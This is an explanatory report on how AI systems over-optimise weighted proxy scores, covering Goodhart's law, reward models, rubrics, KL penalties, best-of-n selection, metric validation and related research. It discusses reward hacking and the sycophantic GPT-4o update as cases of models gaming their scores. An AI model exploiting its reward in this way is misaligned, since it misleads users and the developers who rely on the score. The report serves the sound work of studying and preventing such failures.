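# Over-optimising AI systems against a weighted score of several metrics

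## Weighted scores, proxies and validated ranges

Developers often train AI systems to raise a single score that combines several measurements. For example, a company building a chat assistant may want answers that leave people correctly informed and harm nobody, but it can only check this by paying experts to read the conversation or by asking the user again some weeks later. Training requires judging far too many answers for either method, so the company uses four automated measurements instead: a helpfulness rating from a second AI model, a safety rating from a small model that flags dangerous text, a brevity score based on word count, and a prediction of user approval based on past clicks on a thumbs-up button. It multiplies each by a weight that reflects its importance, adds the results, and trains the assistant to maximise the total. At first, the answers usually improve as the total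 rises. With further training, the total can keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

What the designers want is the *goal*. Each cheap measurement that stands in for it is a *proxy metric*, or metric for short, and the number that multiplies a metric is its *weight*. Adding the products gives the *weighted score*:

S = w1·m1 + w2·m2 + ... + wn·mn

where m1 to mn are the values of the metrics and w1 to wn their weights. *Aggregation* is the general name for a rule that turns several metric values into one score, and a weighted sum is only one such rule. Mathematicians call the step from many numbers to one *scalarisation*. *Focal Reward* (2026), a paper on training language models with checklists, treats the construction of a training reward as a problem of this kind.

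The weights in a weighted score determine how much a gain on one metric offsets a loss on another. Suppose that every metric runs from 0 to 1 and that the company gives helpfulness a weight of 0.4, safety 0.3, brevity 0.1 and approval 0.2. An answer that gets 0.8 for helpfulness, 0.9 for safety, 0.5 for brevity and 0.6 for approval scores 0.76 overall. A more flattering answer gets 0.7 for helpfulness and 1.0 for approval, with the other two unchanged, and scores 0.80. It scores higher because the extra approval adds 0.08 and the lost helpfulness subtracts 0.04. Each weight stays the same whatever the metric's level, so a rise in approval from 0.6 to 1.0 adds as much as a rise from 0.2 to 0.6.

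A metric's influence on a weighted score can differ from the weight its designer assigned. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, studied AI judges that score answers against a list of criteria. For each criterion, they measured the gap Δ between the average score of answers that truly meet it and the average score of those that do not. A criterion with weight w then has a coefficient of w·Δ in the expected total, so equal weights give equal influence only if the gaps are equal. With the open model Mistral-7B as judge, the gaps varied widely, with a mean of about 22 on the judge's raw scale and a standard deviation of roughly 9.

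Whether the company can trust the flattering answer's higher total depends on what it knows about approval. Suppose its staff compared approval with expert judgements on a few thousand answers from an earlier assistant. Nearly all of those answers had approval values between 0.3 and 0.7, and within that band the experts also judged the better-liked answers to be better. A metric's *validated range* is the region of behaviour in which somebody has checked that the metric tracks the goal. Nobody at the company has checked answers with an approval value of 1.0, so they fall outside this range. The range also depends on more than the metric's value. If the comparison covered only cooking questions, an answer to a medical question falls outside the range even if its approval value is 0.5.

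### Reward models, rubrics and current practice

Much of the training of language models relies on two kinds of metric. A *reward model* is a model trained on human judgements to score outputs. In the most common kind, as Lambert describes it in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people compare pieces of text and the model learns to predict the probability that a given text would be preferred. A *rubric* is a checklist of weighted written criteria. A second language model judges the output against each criterion in turn.

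Reward models and rubrics have different weaknesses. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, reward models learn from large, noisy collections of judgements and can absorb labelling artefacts and superficial style preferences along with what their developers intended. Rubrics are readable and easy to change, but developers calibrate them against only a small set of human preferences. A reward model's validated range therefore rests on broader evidence than a rubric's, but nobody can fully read what the model has learned.

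Weighted sums are the usual way to turn a rubric into a training reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) defines the reward as the sum over all criteria of weight times score. Its table of methods lists a weighted sum for two well-known systems, RaR and RLCF, both of which write a separate checklist for each prompt. Some other methods in the table instead learn the aggregation or multiply the scores of successive reasoning steps. Fan and colleagues call linear aggregation the default, and it becomes a weighted sum when the task specifies the importance of each criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also presents the normalised weighted sum as the standard choice.

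Evidence on commercial systems is weaker. Shan and Shao read the technical reports of Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4 as signs that production systems increasingly use rubric-like criteria. The GLM-5 report, for instance, lists instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence and consistency over long dialogues. But the companies only partly document these practices, and a list of criteria does not show how the developers combine them. OpenAI discloses a little more. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT on a set of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the model's behaviour.

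### Tuning a policy against the score

The *policy* is the AI system seen as a rule that turns inputs into outputs, which for a chat assistant are prompts and answers. Training adjusts the policy, usually through reinforcement learning. As OpenAI describes it, developers give the model a prompt, have it write responses and rate them according to the reward signals. They then update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely, and repeat this over a great many prompts. The updates depend on the score and not on the goal itself, so if two answers differ in quality but have the same score, training does not favour the better one.

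Developers usually add a brake, which relies on the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the tuned policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. To compute it, one takes answers that the tuned policy writes, divides the probability of each under the tuned policy by its probability under the starting policy, and averages the logarithm of that ratio. The result is zero if the two policies are identical. It grows large if the tuned policy regularly writes things that the starting policy would hardly ever have written. The quantity that training maximises is then, in the form that Shan and Shao give:

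expected score − β · KL(tuned policy, starting policy)

The number β sets how heavily the policy is penalised for moving away from its starting point. A high β keeps the policy close to that point, and a β of zero removes the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but not whether the change is good or bad, or which metric is changing.

A developer can also leave the policy as it is and choose among its outputs. In *best-of-n selection*, the system draws n answers to the same prompt, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert says that the expensive "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques. Rejection sampling, a similar method, also trains the model on the highest-scoring answers. Best-of-n selection still optimises against the score, and does so more strongly as n grows, because a larger draw is more likely to contain an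 answer that the metrics overrate. Reinforcement learning generally moves the outputs much further. Lambert notes that its KL divergence from the starting policy is far higher than that of best-of-n selection.

### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

The general problem predates modern AI. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing on British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known version of Goodhart's law came later: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) credit the modern formulation to Hoskin (1996) and many of the ideas to Campbell (1969) and Goodhart (1975).

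A measure that becomes a target often stays a good measure for a while, so the popular version of Goodhart's law is too strong if taken literally. If it were literally true, nobody would get useful assistants out of proxy metrics. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) states the law in a form that engineers can use. Beyond some critical point, further optimisation of an imperfect proxy lowers performance on the true objective. The paper reports that this often happened across a wide range of environments and reward functions.

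*Over-optimisation* is tuning past the point at which a higher score still means a better result on the goal. For a single metric, the *turning point* is the value beyond which further increases come with a worse result on the goal. It is a property of the system that designers seldom know in advance, whereas the edge of the validated range is how far they have checked. An assistant can keep improving for some time after it leaves the validated range, but its designers can't justify saying so until somebody measures the goal again, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton did with a large reward model in place of human judges.

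Over-optimisation is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. An overfitted model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert distinguishes the two problems by what their diverging curves measure. In overfitting, both curves measure the same task, and performance rises on the training data but falls on fresh data. In over-optimisation, the model gets better at earning the score, but the score diverges from the goal. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, that the reward model's scores improve even on validation data. A team that runs the same metrics on held-out prompts will therefore catch overfitting but miss over-optimisation.

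### Three failures that look alike

When a high score goes with bad behaviour, the metrics may have failed in quite different ways, and the repairs differ too.

A metric may be invalid from the start. Suppose the people who compared answers tended to prefer bulleted lists whatever the lists contained, and a reward model learned that preference and little else. Its scores then measure formatting. Only a better metric can fix this problem, which can be detected before any tuning starts because the scores already don't correlate with the goal on ordinary answers.

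Other metrics are valid within a range and fail outside it. Brevity is a simple example, since cutting an answer from 400 words to 200 often removes padding, but cutting it from 40 words to 10 removes the answer itself. Shan and Shao describe the opposite case, in which rewarding completeness produces long answers with little content. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of rational agents, calls this extremal Goodhart, one of at least four kinds of Goodhart failure, and warns that weak optimisation may give no sign of it. Checking a metric on the untuned system is therefore weak evidence that it will remain valid after tuning.

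Valid metrics can also add up to a bad score. Suppose a rubric for a medical question has three things to include, weighted 5, 3 and 2, and one thing to avoid, weighted −5. The item weighted 5 is the warning that the patient most needs. An answer omits that warning but includes both of the lesser points and avoids the forbidden one. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives credit for avoided faults, so the answer earns 10 points out of 15, or 0.67. The formula in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* only subtracts for faults committed, so the same answer earns 5 out of 10, or 0.5. Both scores are far too high for an answer without the vital warning, even though the judge assessed every criterion correctly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) identifies this weakness of weighted sums, in which strong performance on additional criteria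 can offset failure on essential ones.

An expert who reads each metric separately can usually tell whether a metric has left its validated range or the metrics have been combined badly. If a metric has left its range, the expert will disagree with its value, as when a poor answer has an approval score of 1.0. The expert will accept every value but disagree with the total when the combination is at fault. For example, an assistant that refuses harmless requests may well deserve its high safety rating and its low helpfulness rating, but the weights made the gain in safety rating count for more than the loss in helpfulness.

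A weighted score can include a metric that is valid only within a limited range and also combine its metrics badly. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it noticeably sycophantic, and withdrew it within days. Among other changes, the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI regards that signal as often useful but found that it can favour agreeable answers, which suggests that its valid range is limited. The company also believes that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check, which would be a fault in how the signals were combined. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish the weights.

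The rest of this report covers metrics that are valid only within a limited range and metrics that are combined badly. Choosing the weights and stopping point carefully can help when a metric is valid within a known range, but it can't fix a metric that was never valid.

### The order of the work

Designers first establish the range in which each metric tracks the goal, since a weight that suits the metric inside that range may be useless outside it. They then set the weights, which determine how much of one metric can be traded for another. Next they choose how to aggregate the metrics, because some failures, like the missing medical warning, should not be offset by gains elsewhere, and a weighted sum always lets a large enough gain offset them. They then limit the tuning so that the policy stays in the range where the metrics track the goal. Throughout, they check the result against a *held-out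 measure*, a measurement of the goal that they keep out of the score and use only for this check. If the held-out measure falls while the score rises, they re-examine the ranges, because the policy may be producing kinds of answers that were absent when they compared the metrics with the goal.

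## Why the best-scoring system tends to lie at or past the edge of the range

Several separate mechanisms tend to push the highest-scoring policy to or past the edge of the range where the metrics track the goal. This makes tuning riskier than it would be if that policy usually sat in the middle. One of these mechanisms operates even when every measurement is exact, as an example with two metrics can show.

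### A linear score under a linear budget

Suppose the designers of a system have validated two metrics, x1 and x2, between 0 and 1. In that range, each unit of a metric adds one unit of true value on the goal. Above 1, the relationship reverses, and a metric at level x contributes 3 − 2x, which is zero at x = 1.5 and −3 at x = 3. The system's true value is the sum of the two contributions. Raising a metric uses up a limited resource, such as the length of an answer, and x2 uses three times as much per unit as x1. The system can reach any combination of non-negative values in which x1 + 3·x2 is at most 3. The score gives each metric a weight of 0.5.

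A unit of budget adds 0.5 to the score if it goes to x1 and about 0.17 if it goes to x2. Because the score and the cost are both linear, these rates never change, so the score is highest when x1 gets everything. The table shows the system as budget moves from x2 to x1.

| x1 | x2 | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 1.17 | −0.67 |
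| 3 | 0 | 1.50 | −3.00 |

The score is highest at (3, 0), where the true value is −3, compared with zero for a system that does nothing. Moving budget to x1 raises both the score and the true value until x1 reaches 1. After that, the score keeps rising at the same rate, while the true value falls three and a half times as fast as it rose.

If the designers now cap both metrics at 1, so that higher values earn nothing, the optimum moves to (1, 2/3), with a score of 0.83 and a true value of 1.67, the highest that the budget allows. Because x1 still offers the better return, the best-scoring system raises it exactly to its cap and spends the rest of the budget on x2. Different weights would only change which corner is optimal. A cap therefore brings the system back to the edge of the range and no further, so a cap in the wrong place does real damage.

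The same reasoning applies to any number of metrics. From any point inside the allowed region, moving in some direction raises a linear score. Moving that way until reaching a constraint, then along that constraint until reaching another, eventually leads to a corner. With ten capped metrics and a single budget, the best score comes from raising metrics to their caps in order of weight per unit of cost, highest first, until the budget runs out. Ties aside, at most one of the ten ends up strictly between zero and its cap.

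Reinforcement learning has a similar structure even without an explicit budget. Karwowski and colleagues describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the achievable lists of frequencies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Expected reward is a linear function on this solid, so finding the best policy means maximising a linear function under linear constraints, which is called a linear programme. At least one optimal policy lies at a corner, where the system always takes the same action in a given situation.

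### Selection favours errors

Measurement errors also push the winner outwards. Suppose a team has 1,000 equally good candidate answers and a metric that scores each of them with a random error. The errors are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so the metric is right on average. If the team picks the candidate with the highest score, that candidate's error is about 3.2 on average, and its whole lead is due to error because the candidates are equally good. The winner's average error grows slowly with the number of candidates, from about 2.5 for 100 to about 3.9 for 10,000. Decision analysts call this overestimation of the winner the optimiser's curse.

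Choosing the system with the highest score favours candidates whose scores are overestimates. Errors are likely to be larger outside the validated range, where nobody has checked the metric, so the winner tends to come from there. Suppose 900 candidates lie inside the range and have errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while 100 lie outside it and have errors with a standard deviation of 2. The largest overestimate averages about 1.6 among the 900 and about 5 among the 100. The winner therefore almost always comes from outside the range, although only one candidate in ten does.

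Combining several metrics into one score is a partial remedy. If the team averages four metrics whose errors are independent, the standard deviation of the error halves, and the winner's average error falls from 3.2 to 1.6. This is a good reason to prefer a weighted score to a single metric, but this much improvement requires independent errors. Four reward models that all learned from labellers who prefer bulleted lists will overrate the same answers. If their errors are identical, the average is no better than any one of them, and the winner's error stays at 3.2. If the errors are partly shared, averaging helps, but adding more metrics soon makes little difference. When the correlation between any two errors is 0.5, four metrics reduce the winner's average error to about 2.6, and a hundred metrics reduce it only to about 2.3.

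### Regressional and extremal Goodhart

In practice candidates do differ in quality, so selecting on a noisy metric still helps. Suppose quality and error each have a standard deviation of 1. The winner among 1,000 candidates then scores about 4.6 above the average, and on average half of this is quality and half is error. The team gets an answer about 2.3 better than average, which is a large gain but only half the gain in score.

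Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, call this shortfall regressional Goodhart and give a simple model of it, M = G + noise, where M is the metric and G the goal. Selecting for high M also selects for high noise, and this happens with any inexact metric. In this model, stricter selection on M still raises the expected value of G, but by less than it raises M. *Embedded Agency* treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind of Goodhart failure to beat, because a statistician who knows the size of the noise can use Bayes' rule to discount high scores, by one half in the example.

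Extremal Goodhart, the failure of a metric outside its valid range, is more dangerous because discounting the score by a fixed proportion doesn't help. *Embedded Agency* likens the difference between the two kinds to that between interpolation and extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant subdivide extremal failures by why the relationship between the metric and the goal breaks down.

One cause, called model insufficiency, is a model that is too simple. Suppose the goal is really x − 0.1·x³ and the designers use x as their metric. Between 0 and 1 the metric is never off by more than 0.1, and a modest validation study might well miss the difference. But the goal peaks when x is about 1.8 and turns negative when x passes 3.2. The cubic term applies at every x, but selecting for high x moves the system to where the term is large enough to matter.

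The other cause is a change in regime, where the relationship itself changes beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of instruments that read too low once the wind exceeds the speed they were built for. The two-metric example above is another case, since true value tracks each metric perfectly up to 1 and then reverses. The difference between the two causes matters when planning a validation study, because more data from inside the range can reveal a missing cubic term, but no amount of it can reveal a reversal that begins at the boundary.

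### Attributes that the score leaves out

In the two-metric example, the score at least included everything that mattered. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analysed scores that leave something out. In their model, the designers care about a number of attributes of the world, and the score depends on only some of them. The model makes the following assumptions:

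- The goal improves whenever any attribute rises and the others stay the same.
- All attributes compete for limited resources, so that raising any of them uses some up.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The score rises continuously with every attribute that it includes.
- The optimiser continues until the score is as high as it can get.

Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every attribute omitted from the score ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly without reducing the score and use the freed resources to improve an attribute that the score includes. The score would then rise, so the process could not yet have settled.

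Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommender system whose designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the score because these are easier to measure. As optimisation proceeds, the total value to the designers rises, levels off and then falls. They eventually end up worse off than at the start, whichever two attributes they choose. If no attribute can go below zero, revenue and engagement end at about 7.1 each, for a total of 14.1, whereas setting all four attributes to 5 would have given 20. Revenue and engagement had the right weights relative to each other in the score, so the loss comes entirely from leaving out the other two attributes.

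A second theorem shows that optimisation eventually pushes value below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This result holds if and only if, for every level of value, the set of states that the resources allow and that reach at least that level is compact. Roughly, compactness means that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the resources or takes value below that level.

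In *Against Proxy Optimization*, forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*, the philosopher Neth finds the compactness condition both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because an attribute's minimum may not be low. In one of Neth's examples, the true value is x + y, 2^x + 2^y cannot exceed 20, neither attribute can go below zero, and the score counts only x. Full optimisation leads to a true value of about 4.25, which is better than starting at (2, 2), where the value is 4, but worse than starting at (3, 3), where it is 6. The condition is too strong because it excludes every goal with a limit to how bad things can get, even though optimising a partial score can clearly do harm in those cases too.

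Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every achievable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. When it holds, optimisation eventually leaves the designers worse off than when they began. This version is more useful to someone building a score, because they can ask of each attribute the score omits whether any achievable gain elsewhere would make up for losing it altogether. Presumably no gain would make up for losing the accuracy of medical answers, but one may well make up for losing the variety of an assistant's greetings. Like the theorems it builds on, Neth's result concerns the long run and does not indicate how soon the loss will come.

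### When the failure is mild or absent

Diminishing returns can make the problem better or worse, depending on where they occur. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, they help to cause over-optimisation if they apply to the goal. As an attribute becomes more plentiful, each extra unit of resource spent on it adds less value, while a unit spent on an increasingly scarce attribute would add more. An optimiser that ignores the scarce attributes keeps moving resources away from them after the trade has stopped being worthwhile.

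Diminishing returns in the score have the opposite effect. If the designers in the two-metric example score the square root of each metric, further gains in x1 count for less and less, and the optimum moves from the corner to (2.25, 0.25). The true value there is −1.25, up from −3. The system still ends up well past the edge of the range, because the curve of the score doesn't depend on where that edge is. Costs that rise with each attribute also discourage extremes. They explain why the recommender splits its resources evenly between revenue and engagement, but they don't protect diversity or well-being, which the score omits.

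Limiting what the optimiser can affect is a more reliable safeguard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that over-optimisation disappears if the omitted attributes stay fixed and the score values the included ones as the designers do. They also show that small steps are safe under weaker conditions. The score must include the attributes that currently bring the most value per unit of resource, and the optimiser must not waste resources. A higher score then means a better result, but only near the starting point, so the designers have to revise the score as the system moves. Neth points out that designers usually lack the knowledge of the true value that they need to choose the right attributes.

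#### Light and heavy tails

Whether selecting on a noisy metric gives good results depends largely on how often very large errors occur. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential function, and light-tailed otherwise. Normal errors are light-tailed. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the tail of the error distribution affects tuning with a KL penalty, which penalises a policy for moving away from its starting point. They write the reward as the sum of true utility and an error.

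If the reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³ for large t. A policy could raise the chance of a reward above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand. This adds at least 1 to the average reward, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. Raising the chance of a reward above a million to one in a million adds at least as much, with a far smaller KL divergence. When the heavy tail comes from the error and the utility is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly more useful than the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. The theorem shows that these policies exist, but Kwa and colleagues think actual training would more likely end up elsewhere.

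The result reverses if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the utility, and the utility has no upper limit. Relaxing the KL penalty then lets the expected utility grow without bound, even though the errors still inflate the score.

Kwa and colleagues then looked at the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other called Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores were approximately normal on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, but harder to classify on random strings of tokens. They also searched for strings with exceptionally high rewards. A policy that produced the best of these 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 in average reward, with a KL divergence of more than 13. These results suggest light tails, although any search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

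These reward models may still be unsafe to optimise. Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed over-optimisation in their experiments with reward models, which should not have happened if the errors were light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors are not independent, because outputs that a reward model overrates may have features that people dislike, such as flattery. A bounded score, such as a sum of metrics that each run from 0 to 1, rules out catastrophic Goodhart in the strict sense. But the two-metric example has no random errors and still ends at −3, so a designer can't rely on light tails alone.

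#### The angle between score and goal

Karwowski and colleagues use a polytope to derive another condition and a rule for when to stop. They treat the proxy reward and the true reward as two arrows and measure the angle between them, after removing differences that no choice of policy can affect. If the angle is zero, both rewards rank all policies in the same order. If it is below 90 degrees, improving the proxy almost always improves the true reward at first.

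The true reward can start to fall once the policy reaches a face of the polytope. An optimiser that always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest follows a straight line inside the polytope. At a face it can't go further in that direction, so it turns and slides along the surface, and it turns again at later faces. Each stretch still raises the proxy, but if its direction is more than 90 degrees from that of the true reward, the true reward falls. This can happen with no random error and no turning point in any metric, because it requires only that the two linear rewards differ and that the boundary deflects the path.

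The stopping rule follows from the same picture. If the designers know that the true reward lies within 30 degrees of the proxy, but not in which direction, a step is certain to help only if it makes an angle of less than 60 degrees with the proxy. They should therefore stop when the path turns further than that. In general, the limit is 90 degrees minus the bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues prove that their method of early stopping avoids over-optimisation, and they bound how far the result can fall short of the best achievable one. However, the designers may stop while the true reward is still rising. They also need a bound on the angle, which for a chat assistant they could only estimate by comparing the score with direct measurements of the goal.

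Karwowski and colleagues found that further optimisation eventually lowered the true reward in 19.3% of cases. Their experiments covered 30,400 data points from small artificial environments, such as grids and random decision problems. The proxies mixed the true reward with a second, randomly drawn reward in varying proportions. The 19.3% figure therefore depends on the choice of mixtures and environments, and it can't serve as an estimate for language models. The results do show that an imperfect proxy is often harmless in such environments, even under strong optimisation.

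### Whether strong failure is the default

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*) distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising the metric becomes useless for the goal, from a strong form, in which it becomes harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*) drop the assumption that this discrepancy is independent of the goal. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect when the tails are light, and they give a heavy-tailed example in which over-optimisation occurs.

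Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use these results to argue that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI. They say optimisation stays useful if the goal has a heavier tail than the discrepancy, but they consider this unlikely for systems meant to satisfy complex human preferences, because the discrepancy can grow along every dimension that the score leaves unconstrained. Nobody can check the tail directly, because nobody can write the goal as a formula. They conclude that developers can't locate the breaking point in advance and that optimisation needs a principled limit, such as stopping early with a safety margin or restricting the model's capacity. Their main concern is losing control of future systems, but the argument up to this point applies to any proxy.

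The claim about the default is a judgement, not a theorem. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the underlying results cover only specific families of distributions, and the choice of family matters. Kwa and colleagues describe a case in which selection fails even though both the goal and the errors have light tails and the errors average zero at every level of quality. Only mediocre outputs have noisy scores in this case, so the highest scores go to mediocre outputs with large positive errors, and even the strictest selection leaves the expected quality within the mediocre band. This supports the worry that dependence between errors and quality can do harm without heavy tails. However, the tails that Kwa and colleagues measured were mostly light, and most of Karwowski and colleagues' runs showed no decline. Neither finding comes from a commercial system under heavy tuning, so how often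 strong failure occurs in practice is unknown.

Even if strong failure is uncommon, a designer who can't tell beforehand whether a particular score will fail needs a way to stop tuning in time. With Karwowski and colleagues' rule, designers can find a safe stopping point without fully knowing the goal, as long as they have a bound on how far the score departs from it. Neth suggests a simpler policy of stopping when the true value starts to fall and then looking for a better proxy. Under this policy, designers don't need to know the turning point in advance, but they must be able to tell that things are getting worse, and some harms appear only after a delay.

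## Establishing where each metric can be trusted

Designers can learn much of what they need to know about a metric before tuning starts. They choose a measure of the goal and collect outputs at every level of the metric, including levels that the untuned system rarely reaches. They then plot this measure against the metric, mark where the curve turns down and how sure they are of that point, and record where they had too few outputs to tell.

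The measure of the goal can be slow and expensive, such as expert ratings for the chat assistant, because it has to cover only a few thousand outputs. But it must not share the metric's faults. If the company checked its approval predictor against more thumbs-up clicks, both would favour flattering answers, so the check would miss the fault.

Training a second reward model on separate data takes fewer resources. Lambert describes how Bai and colleagues did this in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, tuned a policy against the first model and scored it with the second. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check can expose quirks that one model learned from its half of the data, but not a bias that all the labellers share.

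### Sampling, plotting and marking the turning point

A random sample of ordinary outputs is a poor basis for the plot, because tuning moves the system to scores that ordinary outputs rarely get. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) calculates this mismatch for best-of-n selection. When a system returns the best of 64 answers, that answer is in the top 1% of the model's usual answers about half the time. A random sample of 1,000 answers contains only about ten from that top 1%. The company should therefore generate many answers to each prompt, score them all, and send the experts a similar number from each level of approval. If high-approval answers are scarce, it can ask the assistant to flatter the user, or it can use answers from an earlier, over-tuned version.

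Suppose the company does this and gets the following ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Approval | Answers rated | Average expert rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.5 | 200 | 0.54 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.61 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 200 | 0.68 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.60 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 12 | 0.55 |

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two averages of 200 ratings each has a standard error of 0.025. The fall in average rating from 0.70 to 0.60 is four times that, so it is almost certainly real. The rise from 0.68 to 0.70 could easily be noise. The turning point probably lies between metric scores of 0.6 and 0.8, and a cautious company would end the validated range near 0.6. The company has only 12 answers with scores above 0.9, so it should mark that region as unknown instead of drawing a smooth curve through it.

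Picking out the highest point after seeing the data can also make a flat curve appear to decline, because some point in the middle will often be highest by luck. Gui and colleagues therefore calculate a 95% interval wide enough to cover all the comparisons at once, and count a decline only if the whole interval for the drop lies above zero. In one of their tests, a reward model called Tulu scored 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems. When the model was given the answers without the questions, accuracy peaked at best-of-4 and was 6.0 percentage points lower at best-of-256, with an interval from 3.2 to 8.8. When it was given shuffled questions, accuracy peaked at best-of-16 and then dropped by 1.0 point, but the interval ran from −1.4 to 3.4, so only the first result establishes a decline. As a second safeguard, they choose a limit on n using half of the data and test it on the other half.

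Gui and colleagues also rank each answer only against other answers to the same prompt. Otherwise, approval could look more informative than it is, because easy questions may get both better answers and happier users. They prove that the average quality of the answers chosen by best-of-n selection can fall as n grows only if the curve of quality against rank turns down somewhere. The result of best-of-n selection depends mostly on roughly the top 1/n of the curve. With 32 answers per prompt, the designers can therefore judge selection from up to 32 answers but not from 1,000, because a curve that is still rising at the end of the data may turn down just beyond it.

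Turning points may be uncommon, and they can be specific to one kind of task. Gui and colleagues checked 13 reward models on five tasks with verifiable answers. In six of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers was worse on average than an answer picked at random. All six involved writing code, so a team that had validated these models only on maths would have missed the problem. Accuracy with one model, Eurus-RM-7B, peaked at best-of-2 and had fallen 5.9 points by best-of-32. Three others, including the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron, made results worse as soon as the system chose among more than one answer.

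In the same data, a reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted these failures about as well as the shape of the curve did, so an accuracy test is still a useful first screen. The curve is more useful for deciding how strongly to select, because it shows where the harm begins.

### The gold-standard experiments

Most later measurements of over-optimisation follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Measuring the goal at many levels of tuning takes far more human judgements than most teams can pay for, so the study replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, called the gold model. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept a tenth of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised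 against the smaller models and tracked the gold model's score.

The gold score first rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fit the curves well, where R is the gain in gold score and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

best-of-n selection: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

Roughly, α is the initial gain per unit of distance, and β is the rate at which that gain declines. Both coefficients differ between the two methods, and this β is not the weight of a KL penalty. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart, the failure of the reward model on outputs unlike its training data. Regressional Goodhart, the ordinary effect of noise, appears as the gap between α and the steeper slope of the small model's own score.

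Each formula implies that the gain peaks. For best-of-n selection, the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where its slope becomes infinite.

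In an invented example, a modest error in β changes the best n nearly tenfold. The KL divergence of best-of-n selection is log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the peak is at d = 2.5, which means choosing from about 1,400 answers. If β is really 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, or about 150 answers. But the curve is flat near its top, so a designer who is unsure where the peak is can stop somewhat early and lose little. If β is 0.2 and the designer stops at 150 answers, the gain is 1.20 instead of 1.25.

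Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions still held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less over-optimisation, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly beat chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect, since policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence.

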